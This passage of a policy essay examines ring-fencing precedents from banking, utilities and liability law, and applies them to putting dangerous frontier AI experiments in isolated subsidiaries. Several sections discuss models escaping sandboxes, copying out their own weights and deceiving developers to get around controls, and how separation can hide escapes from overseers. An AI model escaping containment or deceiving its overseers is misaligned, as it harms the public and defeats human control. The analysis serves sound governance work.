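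That same month, HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the failed British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, and the British government relaxed its ring-fencing rules so that HSBC could fund it. The change helped to protect the failed bank's customers and was probably sensible, but it also shows that authorities may relax a legal boundary in a crisis if they think that doing so will cause less harm than keeping it.

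### Loosening the fence

The Skeoch review recommended keeping the ring-fence for now. It predicted that the benefits would shrink as the resolution regime matured, and proposed eventually letting the authorities release banks that they could safely resolve.

The government has since kept the ring-fencing rules but loosened them. In February 2025 it raised the deposit threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion and exempted retail-focused banks that do little trading. Five groups now have ring-fenced banks, down from seven at the time of the review.

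In May 2026 HM Treasury announced a larger package. Its main proposal would let a ring-fenced bank carry out otherwise forbidden activities worth up to 10% of its risk-weighted assets for credit risk, which the government estimates could support up to £80 billion of financing. The PRA also said it would consult on letting ring-fenced banks share staff, systems and other operational resources more freely with the rest of their groups. It reasoned that newer rules may already keep essential services running if part of a group fails.

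HM Treasury refused a request from some banks to move funding across the ring-fence without holding capital against the risk. The government decided that this would make the two sides financially dependent on each other, and some of the banks had raised a similar concern.

HM Treasury (2026) consulted on the details from July to 8 September. The government plans to introduce the new allowance through secondary legislation after Parliament passes the Financial Services and Markets Bill, and the PRA would change its own rules separately.

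Warwick Business School's *Ringing the changes*, an article based on the repo study, argues that the package would make ring-fenced banks' assets harder for outsiders to understand by letting the banks invest in a wider range of firms. It also objects to dismantling a working system when nobody can be sure that a bail-in would succeed in a crisis. The article overstates the evidence that the fence works, which is untested because no British group with a ring-fenced bank has failed since 2019. But its concern is reasonable, because banks pay for the fence every year while the main benefit would appear only in a crisis, which creates pressure to loosen it in quiet years.

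### Portland General Electric and Enron

Enron, an energy trading company based in Houston, bought Oregon's largest electricity utility, Portland General Electric (PGE), in 1997. Oregon's utility commission had to approve the purchase and used that power to set conditions. The most important one barred PGE from paying Enron a dividend that would take PGE's equity below 48% of its capital, unless the commission agreed. PGE also kept its own accounts and borrowed in its own name.

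Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after a huge accounting fraud was exposed. PGE did not go bankrupt and continued to supply electricity. Enron still owned PGE and might have put it into bankruptcy too, so in September 2002 PGE issued a single special share, often called a golden share, to an independent holder whose consent it would need before filing voluntarily. In 2006 Enron began distributing PGE's shares to its creditors, and PGE became an independent company again.

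The ring-fence protected PGE's electricity business better than it protected PGE's employees and customers. Many employees had put their retirement savings into Enron shares and lost most of the money. Customers had paid for income taxes in their electricity bills. PGE passed that money to Enron, which filed a joint tax return for the group and paid little tax. In response, Oregon changed its law on utility taxes in 2005. PGE also faced possible liability for Enron's unpaid taxes and pension shortfalls, because federal law can hold every company in a group responsible for them.

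The conditions helped PGE survive, but it was also a profitable business with a local monopoly, and Enron's creditors stood to gain from keeping it healthy. Still, the limit on dividends meant that Enron could not simply have taken PGE's cash as its own finances deteriorated.

### Oncor and Energy Future Holdings

Oncor, which runs power lines in Texas, had a more complete ring-fence and a parent with much more debt. In 2007 a group of private equity firms bought the parent, TXU, for about $45 billion, mostly with borrowed money, and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. The buyers were partly betting that natural gas would stay expensive, since high gas prices raised the price of electricity from the company's coal and nuclear plants. Gas prices fell, and Energy Future Holdings filed for bankruptcy in April 2014 with more than $40 billion of debt.

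The buyers had agreed to separate Oncor from the rest of the group before they completed the purchase. The main protections were:

- a board with a majority of independent directors, who could block dividends;
- a limit on dividends that would push Oncor's debt above 60% of its capital;
- separate accounts, offices and borrowing, with no promise to repay the parent's debts;
- an outside investor, which bought almost 20% of Oncor in 2008 and appointed directors of its own.

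The outside investor made a difference because it had its own money at stake and could have used its board seats to object if Energy Future Holdings had tried to strip cash or assets from Oncor. The separate accounts and offices also made it harder for creditors to argue that a court should pool Oncor's assets with its parent's.

Oncor stayed out of the bankruptcy and continued to borrow and invest. The ring-fence also stayed in place through the search for a new owner. NextEra Energy offered to buy Oncor but wanted the power to replace Oncor's independent directors and to remove limits on dividends. The Texas utility commission rejected the deal in 2017. Sempra Energy agreed to keep the main protections and bought the parent's stake of about 80% in 2018 for roughly $9.5 billion.

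These two well-known successes can't show how often ring-fencing works. Companies can also use the same techniques mainly for their owners' benefit. In January 2001, PG&E Corporation of California ring-fenced its unregulated power business, about three months before its utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, went bankrupt. The ring-fence kept that business out of reach of the utility's creditors.

### A fence around the danger

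The ring-fences around British retail banks, PGE and Oncor protect the business inside from outside risks, whereas a ring-fence around high-risk AI research would have to contain the risks created by the research itself.

Germany's banking ring-fence is a closer precedent because it puts the risky trading inside the fence. The law applies to a bank with trading assets above €100 billion, or with total assets of at least €90 billion of which more than 20% are trading assets. Such a bank must either stop certain kinds of trading or move them to an independent company. According to the Skeoch review, no bank had created such a company by 2022, because they had all stayed under the thresholds or given up the trading.

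A similar rule for AI might persuade developers to drop experiments they could do without, which would be a good result even if nobody built an isolated unit. It might also encourage them to understate the danger of their tests. Regulators can check a bank's trading assets against audited accounts, but there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an experiment is.

Independent directors would still be useful if they controlled specific decisions. Oncor's directors could stop the parent from taking out too much money. An AI developer's isolated unit needs a similar check on the parent taking out a model too early, so its directors could have a veto over moving models to staff use or weakening a network barrier. Their job would be harder, because Oncor's directors could compare a proposed dividend with a numerical limit, and developers have no agreed number for whether a model is safe to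 move. A veto also applies only to decisions that people bring to the board, so it would not stop a model from escaping through a hole in its sandbox.

Arm's-length dealing carries over to AI companies as written agreements about shared systems. Pirbright showed the need for such agreements. In a bank, the agreement mainly ensures that the retail side doesn't lend to the trading side too cheaply. For an isolated unit, the price of computing time matters less than who controls the computers. After OpenAI's containment failure in July 2026, an AI developer should also be more reluctant than the PRA to allow shared operational resources.

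The British ban on most exposures to other financial firms suggests a stricter approach, in which the unit has no connection to certain systems. The ban is the nearest banking equivalent of an air gap, but a breach of an air gap is harder to detect, because a computer network can contain a route that nobody knew about, while a bank records its loans in its accounts.

Outside supervision is the most valuable of these devices, but a company can't fully reproduce it on its own. Enron accepted conditions on PGE because it needed Oregon's permission to buy the utility. The Texas commission could reject a buyer that wanted to remove Oncor's protections, and British regulators can break up a bank. A frontier developer generally doesn't need anyone's permission to run a dangerous experiment, and it could decline to renew the contract of any inspector it hired.

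Capital requirements and limits on dividends could keep money in the isolated unit to compensate people it harmed, and a subsidiary with more to lose has more reason to be careful. These rules would not help with containment, though, because equity can absorb a trading loss but can't bring back a stolen or escaped model.

Financial failures are also usually slow enough for people to repair the ring-fence. PGE issued its golden share almost ten months after Enron went bankrupt, and the share could still serve its purpose. An AI developer might have only hours, as OpenAI did in September 2026, so it has to test its barriers and its way of stopping a job before the experiment begins.

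## What happens to liability and legal duties when dangerous work moves into a subsidiary?

A frontier developer that moves its dangerous research into a subsidiary may reduce what it would have to pay after an accident without making an accident less likely. Corporate lawyers recommend subsidiaries as a way to limit liability. *Have You Ring-Fenced Your Subsidiaries?* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which called ring-fenced subsidiaries the best available defence for managing exposure to lawsuits. The firm was writing about product and environmental claims against listed companies in general, a group that includes Meta, Google's parent and, since November 2026, Anthropic.

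### When the parent has to pay

Under limited liability, if a subsidiary owes $10 billion and has $1 billion, its owner ordinarily loses the $1 billion and the creditors never recover the other $9 billion. One justification for the rule is that it lets people buy shares without watching everything a company does. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, note that this benefit largely disappears when the shareholder is a parent company. A parent usually appoints the subsidiary's directors and knows its business well.

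Courts can make an exception to limited liability, known as "piercing the veil," and hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary if the parent has abused the corporate form, for instance by committing fraud or ignoring the formalities that keep the two companies separate. The parent can also be liable for its own actions. The leading American case on this is *United States v. Bestfoods*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1998.

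The case concerned a badly polluted chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had once owned the plant through a subsidiary, and the government wanted CPC to help pay for the clean-up. The Superfund law of 1980 makes the "owner or operator" of a toxic site pay, but Congress had not explained when a parent company counts as an operator. *United States v. Bestfoods* (Hopkins, 1999) describes years of disagreement between appeals courts. Some held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to do so. Others held the parent liable only if they could pierce the corporate veil.

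The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The parent must manage or direct operations "having to do with the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste", as quoted in FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*. Approving budgets, monitoring performance and setting general policies are ordinary oversight and do not make the parent an operator. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider the role of one CPC manager, who had no job at the subsidiary but had played a prominent part in its decisions about pollution.

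That manager's position would be common in an AI company. If a developer's own security staff set the network rules for an isolated subsidiary, monitored its experiments and controlled the halt system, they would be directing the operations related to leakage. A court might not apply *Bestfoods* to an AI accident, because the case interprets a pollution law, but ordinary negligence law also holds a parent company responsible for its own carelessness. The parent would normally have trained the model, handed over the weights and supplied the computers, and an injured person could sue it over any of those acts.

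A subsidiary would protect an AI developer from liability less reliably than its formal separation suggests. The developer could improve its protection by staying out of the subsidiary's containment decisions, which is unfortunate because most of the people who understand containment probably work for the developer.

English law creates a similar temptation. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the British parent of a copper mine over polluted water, without deciding whether the parent was liable. The judges relied partly on documents in which the parent had taken responsibility for environmental standards across the group. A frontier developer that publishes a group-wide safety framework and supervises its subsidiaries' compliance might face a similar argument.

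### The judgment-proof problem

If limited liability does hold, the subsidiary may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company has too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance, because it bears only part of the cost of an accident. It may also carry on an activity that would not be worth the risk if it had to pay in full.

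Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $40 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so it is worth buying. A parent company that would have to pay for the full $10 billion of harm would buy it, because its expected liability would fall by $50 million.

Suppose a $40 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. A subsidiary with $1 billion in assets can lose only $1 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected payment by just $5 million, from $10 million to $5 million. The expected saving is 0.5% of the subsidiary's assets, up to the full $10 billion, so the subsidiary would need $8 billion in assets to break even.

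| Assets that injured people can reach | Expected liability saved | Buys the $40 million precaution? | Harm left unpaid after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | No | $9 billion |
| $5 billion | $25 million | No | $5 billion |
| $8 billion | $40 million | Indifferent | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $50 million | Yes | None |

The incentive is even weaker for precautions that limit the damage from an accident, such as a faster way to halt a job. Suppose a $40 million halt system would cut the harm from $10 billion to $5 billion without changing the 1% chance of an accident. A fully liable parent again saves $50 million. The subsidiary with $1 billion saves nothing, because an accident of either size would bankrupt it.

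Some economists have argued that a poor company may be more careful than this. If an accident bankrupts the company, it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so the precaution effectively costs it less than the full price. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) traces this argument to a 1990 paper by Beard and replies that a company run for its shareholders would pay out its spare cash as dividends. Each dollar spent on safety would then cost the shareholders a full dollar. A parent can easily take cash out of a wholly owned subsidiary, which is why the limits on dividends at Portland General Electric and Oncor mattered so much. Beard's effect is tiny in the AI example. With the precaution in place, an accident destroys the subsidiary 0.5% of the time, so the $40 million costs it the equivalent of $39.8 million.

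The calculation omits several reasons a real parent company would be more careful. An accident at a subsidiary would still damage the parent's reputation, frighten its customers and attract regulators' scrutiny. OpenAI's containment failures in 2026 delayed its research by weeks, regardless of any damages it might owe. Many researchers would also take precautions because they do not want to hurt anyone.

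The effect of a subsidiary also depends on the size of the potential harm. It weakens the parent's incentives to prevent harm most when the damages would exceed the subsidiary's assets but not the parent's. A cyberattack that disabled several large companies or a hospital network might fall in that range. If an experiment could start a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the parent could not pay either, so moving the work into a subsidiary would change its incentives proportionally less.

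### Do companies behave this way?

The *Bestfoods* decision provides the best test because it changed the law in some parts of the United States and left it much the same in others. Akey and Appel (*Journal of Finance*, 2021) compared plants in regions where courts had held parents liable fairly broadly before 1998 with plants in regions where courts had already required veil-piercing. The two groups were almost the same size. The study used plants' reports of toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency for 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each.

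In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Akey and Appel compared plants belonging to the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, so differences in how careful owners are cannot easily explain the result. The plants did not produce noticeably more or hire more people. But they cut back on production changes that control pollution, such as modifying equipment, by 15% to 17%.

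The pattern within the sample also fits Shavell's theory. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts, where the parent's protection is worth most. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rewarded volatility, which may apply to technology companies that pay heavily in shares and options. In a 2018 draft, Akey and Appel found no effect at plants that had no parent to protect.

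The increase of 5% to 9% is modest, though other hazardous waste rules that still applied to these plants may have limited it. Factories also release chemicals routinely and in measurable amounts, whereas a serious laboratory accident might happen once in decades. The study is therefore good evidence that parent companies respond to protection from liability, but a poor guide to how much an AI developer would respond.

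Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes an analysis by Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal of about 7,400 businesses belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. Only 6% of the sites did heavily polluting work, and most of those were several layers of ownership below the parent. Sites further down were more likely to be heavy polluters when the group had its headquarters in a state with strict environmental standards, but the layer made almost no difference when the state's standards were weak.

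This is only an association, and chemical groups may have acquired old factories along with the companies that owned them. But the difference between strict and lenient states is hard to explain if liability played no part. Bansal adds that distance makes it harder to prove a parent was involved and easier for the parent to justify not knowing.

A company can go further and hand the work to a business it does not own. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace chemicals that cause disease years after exposure. They examined how many small firms entered different parts of the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed. In a later reprint, they write that the legal changes were linked to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They suggested that large firms were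 shedding hazardous tasks to protect their assets. The delay made this easier because a small company could close before anyone fell ill.

Van 't Veld and colleagues offer another explanation for the same pattern. Small companies may have entered the market because they had less to lose from bankruptcy and could therefore charge less than larger rivals, not because larger companies spun them off. Under both explanations, dangerous work ends up with companies that cannot pay for accidents, but only Ringleb and Wiggins's involves a large company trying to escape its responsibilities.

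*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) examined chemical spills in US states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability, under which a polluter pays even if it was not careless, rose from 27 to 40. After adjusting for the fact that states with worse spills were more likely to adopt the rule, the paper found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills. It also found signs that firms were moving riskier production to small companies. A later version more cautiously concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier work, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

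Alberini and Austin also recount the case of Kepone, a pesticide. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted its production to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the pesticide back. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and emissions sometimes stopped traffic outside. The government ordered the plant dismantled and fined Life Sciences $3.8 million when the company was worth $32. In 1976 a federal court also fined Allied more than $13 million for its own discharges.

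If a developer set up an isolated AI unit mainly to avoid lawsuits, the unit would closely resemble a team of former colleagues who work for one customer and use that customer's materials.

### Oil tankers

The evidence from shipping is more mixed. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled a huge quantity of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which greatly increased what a shipowner might have to pay. Van ’t Veld and colleagues describe how the industry prepared. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. Refiners began to avoid owning oil until it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own the cargo during the voyage, and so carry the risk, for at least ten cents a barrel, or $50,000 on a cargo of half a million barrels.

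Some owners also put each ship in its own company, so that they would lose only one ship after a spill, not the fleet. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Van ’t Veld and colleagues connect the rise to the new law, but the law had been in force for only about a year by 1991, so the two figures cannot show how much of the rise it caused.

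By contrast, *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) found that the oil industry contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Brooks argues that a nearly insolvent contractor is careless and can cause accidents that the oil company still pays for in part. Beyond some point, the extra accidents cost the oil company more than it saves when the contractor goes bankrupt.

These findings are compatible because a shipowner can split up its fleet while an oil company decides it wants its own crews. Brooks adds that a company stops wanting a judgment-proof partner once it expects to pay for that partner's accidents. For AI, this is a reason to avoid rules that clear the parent of responsibility whenever a separate company ran the experiment. If injured people can still sue the developer that trained the model, the developer has a good reason to make sure the subsidiary is careful.

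### Making someone able to pay

Lawmakers have several ways to deal with judgment-proof companies. One is to require a minimum amount of capital, as bank regulators do. In the worked example, the subsidiary would buy the precaution only if it had at least $8 billion, and it would need $10 billion to pay everyone it harmed. A large developer could partly meet such a rule by putting chips and buildings in the subsidiary's name, but the chips would lose value quickly, and lawmakers would have to stop the parent from taking the assets back. Lawmakers would also have to estimate the harm in advance, which is difficult when the experiment is meant to find out what a model can do.

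A guarantee from the parent is simpler. If the parent promises to pay whatever the subsidiary cannot, and injured people can enforce that promise themselves, the saving from the precaution goes back up to $50 million. The guarantee ties up no money until something goes wrong. It also keeps the features of a subsidiary that might improve safety, such as its own directors, staff and budget, and does not expose the subsidiary to the parent's debts. A developer that wants a separate company for containment gives up very little by signing a guarantee, so a refusal would suggest that it has other reasons for wanting one.

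Insurance can work almost as well if the insurer charges according to risk. An insurer that could see the $40 million precaution would cut the subsidiary's premium by about $50 million, so the subsidiary would pay for the precaution. Underground fuel tanks provide some evidence for this. State funds in Michigan and Illinois paid to clean up leaks until both ran out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its own and made tank owners buy commercial insurance. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* reports that the number of leaking tanks in Michigan then fell by more than 20% compared with surrounding states that kept their funds, which meant more than 3,000 leaks were avoided.

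Insurers may refuse to cover dangerous AI experiments, because there are few of them and nobody has a record of losses from which to set premiums. Fuel tanks are easier to insure because they are numerous and similar, so insurers can learn which ones leak. Insurers refused to cover many polluters in the 1980s. According to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, the market for pollution cover had collapsed by the end of 1984.

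American nuclear law deals with that difficulty by pooling the cost of accidents across operators. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $166 million for each reactor it runs. The two layers total about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage, so the public carries the risk of the worst accidents.

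A pool like this would pay injured people, but it would not by itself make a developer careful. Suppose five developers agreed to split the cost of any $10 billion accident equally. The one that ran the experiment would pay $2 billion, and halving the risk would save it only $10 million on average, less than the $40 million cost of the precaution. The other four would save $40 million between them. The members would have a strong interest in inspecting one another's laboratories, but they would need a contract allowing it, which competitors might be slow to sign. The pool could instead charge riskier members more, but it would then need the same information as an insurer.

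None of these arrangements is enough for a harm that exceeds what the whole industry could pay. Shavell's argument implies that governments should regulate such dangers directly. Direct regulation works only if the rules still apply after a developer moves the work to another company.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's definitions closely.

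The affiliate rule prevents a developer from putting training in a subsidiary that sells nothing and then arguing that the subsidiary is too small to regulate. But the rule concerns only size. A company that has not trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer, however rich its parent is, so coverage depends on what the subsidiary does.

| What the subsidiary does | Is it a frontier developer under SB 53? |
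|---|---|
| Trains its own models above the computing threshold | Yes, and a large one if the group has enough revenue |
| Trains the parent's model further, for example to misbehave on purpose | Probably, because the threshold counts the original training as well as later changes |
| Only tests a model that the parent trained | Probably not |

The last row covers much of the research a developer would want to isolate, including most tests of autonomy, biology and cyberattack capabilities. The parent remains a frontier developer and keeps its own duties, but it is much less clear that those duties extend to the subsidiary.

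**Internal use.** Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The law does not define internal use. If the subsidiary counts as part of the developer, its experiments are internal and these duties apply. If it counts as a third party, giving it the model might count as deployment, which carries its own duties. But the law's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model mainly so that someone else can evaluate it. A parent could therefore argue that the experiments are neither internal use nor deployment. The text allows that argument, but a court might well reject it because the law's purpose is fairly clear.

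In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The Californian duty covers incidents involving the developer's own models, so a parent probably has to report an accident at its subsidiary. But because the deadline runs from discovery, a subsidiary that took two weeks to tell its parent would delay the report by two weeks without anyone clearly breaking the law. The two companies could prevent this with a contract requiring the subsidiary to tell the parent within hours.

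California's definition of an incident also leaves out many containment failures, wherever they happen. Theft of weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The only other events that count are catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage) and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. A model that broke into another company's computers during a test but hurt nobody might not qualify as an incident.

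SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical-incident risk if they report a serious danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. Researchers at a subsidiary that only tests models might lose these protections, because their employer is not a frontier developer. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported what they reasonably believed to be a breach of the law. New York's general whistleblower law also covers reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, at any employer.

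Fines in California reach $1 million for each violation, and New York's maximum starts at the same amount. The fines go to the state, and SB 53 does not require insurance or create a fund for people who are hurt, so it does little about a judgment-proof subsidiary. In the worked example, the precaution saves the subsidiary $5 million. Even if skipping it also guaranteed a $1 million fine, the precaution would cost $34 million more than it saved.

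California has a chance to close the gap because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definition of a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department could propose counting any affiliate that holds a frontier model's weights or runs the model with reduced safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Marta Ziosi co-wrote, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York, for example, copied California's definitions, including the gap.

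### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could reveal a good deal about a hazardous subsidiary, but only if the auditor can inspect how the subsidiary uses the model. An auditor limited to the company that trained the model might see its contract with the subsidiary but not the laboratory. Unless the state decides how much access auditors get, developers and auditors will have to agree on it when they write the terms of the first audits.

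The EU's AI Act has a wider gap, which a developer can use without a subsidiary. The act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both exemptions depend on the model's purpose and status, so a deliberately misaligned model kept inside the laboratory could fall outside the act even if the developer's main company built it.

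The exemption is narrower than it sounds if the group also sells the model in Europe. The provider of a model with "systemic risk", broadly one that took more than 10^25 operations to train, must assess the risks of developing it as well as using it, and must protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Developers that sign the safety part of the act's voluntary code of practice also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. This commitment applies even if no one is injured, unlike California's rule on stolen weights.

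European whistleblower rules also depend less on corporate structure. Since August 2026 they have protected people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act, whichever company they work for. But the rules protect a researcher only if there is a breach to report, and research exempt from the Act may not involve one.

A developer also has to decide which of its companies answers to which government. OpenAI splits its EU and Californian duties between two companies. If it added a third for dangerous experiments, neither of the two that answer to regulators would be running them. Regulators could reasonably ask for a written agreement giving the responsible company access to the laboratory and the power to stop its work.

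### Proposals for federal rules

Several groups want the US government to regulate research before release more directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate in September to ask for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. In October, Toh (2026) argued in the Brennan Center's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must address risky internal uses of advanced models.

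*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned proposal published in November, is the most detailed plan for supervising this work. It objects to companies deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and proposes a government hazard scale instead. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together and publish it within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, and set required safeguards for each level. The scale is modelled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the CDC's biosafety levels.

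Ambiguous test results led Anthropic to stop defining its higher levels, and a government scale would have the same problem, though national laboratories could test with secret knowledge that companies lack. The paper also proposes checking the levels against real incidents, and there were many in 2026.

Under the second part of the plan, teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during a model's development. The proposal compares them to bank and nuclear inspectors and to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. They would deal only with national security, so they would have no say over business decisions or what a model may discuss.

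The hazard scale would cover a subsidiary more reliably than the examiners' access would. If the required safeguards depend on how dangerous a model is, they apply wherever the model goes, so a developer can't avoid them by moving it to another company. But the proposal assigns examiners only to companies that develop models. Congress would need to add affiliates and contractors that hold or run those models, or the examiners could lack access to the company that has the model.

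The proposal's liability section, which is narrower than the rest, would make companies that sell AI for high-risk military and intelligence work liable if they knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems. It aims to remove a protection that American courts give military contractors, which can shield them when their equipment fails. The section would not cover an accident in a civilian laboratory, and it contains no rule on capital, insurance or parent guarantees. A defence contractor could therefore still put the work in a subsidiary with little money, and claimants could recover only what the subsidiary owned.

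## Does separation weaken oversight?

When a developer isolates a dangerous experiment from the internet, thieves and most of its staff, fewer people can notice if something goes wrong. Separation could therefore make an accident less likely but increase the expected harm overall, if it also made it much more likely that nobody able to act would find out in time.

Separation lowers the yearly chance of a missed escape only if it lowers p × m, where p is the chance that a model escapes in a given year and m is the chance that nobody who could act on the escape notices it. Suppose separation cuts p from 2% to 1% but raises m from 10% to 30%. The chance of a missed escape then rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. With p halved, m would have to stay below 20% for separation to reduce that chance.

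The product excludes escapes that somebody catches, which separation cuts from 1.8% to 0.7% a year in the example. With those included, separation does more harm than good only if a missed escape is more than 11 times as bad as a caught one. That is easy to believe of a model that can spread to other computers, but less so of one that would have stopped by itself after a few minutes. The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured p or m for an AI company, but failures in other fields show how m can rise.

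### Structural secrecy at NASA

NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on a cold morning in January 1986. The cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, hot gas burned through the joint, and all seven people aboard died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed the disaster partly on structural secrecy, her term for how an organisation's own divisions keep danger signs from the people who could act on them, even when nobody is hiding anything.

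Engineers had known since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, that hot gas could damage the O-rings. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Before each launch, their evidence went up through four levels of review. Each level heard a shorter presentation than the one below, and senior managers relied on the engineers' conclusion that the risk was acceptable. The full record was far too long for anyone at the top to read.

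On a call the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. Managers at Marshall challenged them, Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation, and the senior officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. The presidential commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call. It also criticised managers at Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them to more senior officials.

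The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to please a major customer. Vaughan thought the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, which did not require them to report a concern they considered resolved. If she is right, an AI developer cannot solve the problem by hiring honest managers for its isolated unit. On the commission's account, making the unit a separate company would offer little protection either, because Thiokol was a separate company and still depended on NASA for the contract.

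*Challenger* also shows how a higher m tends to raise p later. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights, and NASA could have redesigned the joint if the people with the authority to stop flights had understood these near misses. When a unit keeps its near misses to itself, nobody outside it can insist on repairs.

In a 1990 article, Vaughan found weaknesses in both external and internal safety oversight at NASA. An outside advisory panel was fairly independent, but it relied on NASA to tell it where the problems were. NASA's internal safety staff had better access to the evidence, but they relied on NASA for their budget and jobs.

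### Oak Ridge: workers who did not know the danger

During the Second World War, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the atomic bomb that scientists were designing at Los Alamos. The Army deliberately told most of the workers nothing about what the uranium was for. The physicist Richard Feynman described the result of this secrecy in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*.

Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle enriched uranium the same way, and they said they would. The Army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and believed the plant would never have that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at keeping a nuclear reaction going, so a far smaller amount in water could release enough radiation to kill people nearby.

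Los Alamos sent Feynman to survey the plant. The dangers he found were easy to fix, for example by storing containers farther apart, but somebody had to know they existed. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, told him to insist that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there fully understood how it worked. The officer in charge agreed, and once Feynman had explained the physics, the plant's own engineers could redesign the process.

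Feynman was a practised storyteller recalling events from thirty years earlier, and no accident had happened. Still, his story describes one way secrecy can raise m. The workers could follow every rule they had and still not recognise a situation that the people who wrote the rules had not foreseen.

An AI company could repeat this mistake with strict need-to-know rules. Under the strictest controls in RAND's study of know-how, a security officer reviews any summary that one researcher writes for another. That officer is checking for secrets and may not notice that the summary omits a hazard. To become safer, Oak Ridge only had to tell the people handling the uranium about the danger, and the Army continued to hide the work from the outside world.

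### Research passed through EcoHealth Alliance

Legal boundaries can hide research from its funders even when the work is not secret. The US National Institutes of Health funded research on bat coronaviruses through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed some of the money and laboratory work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

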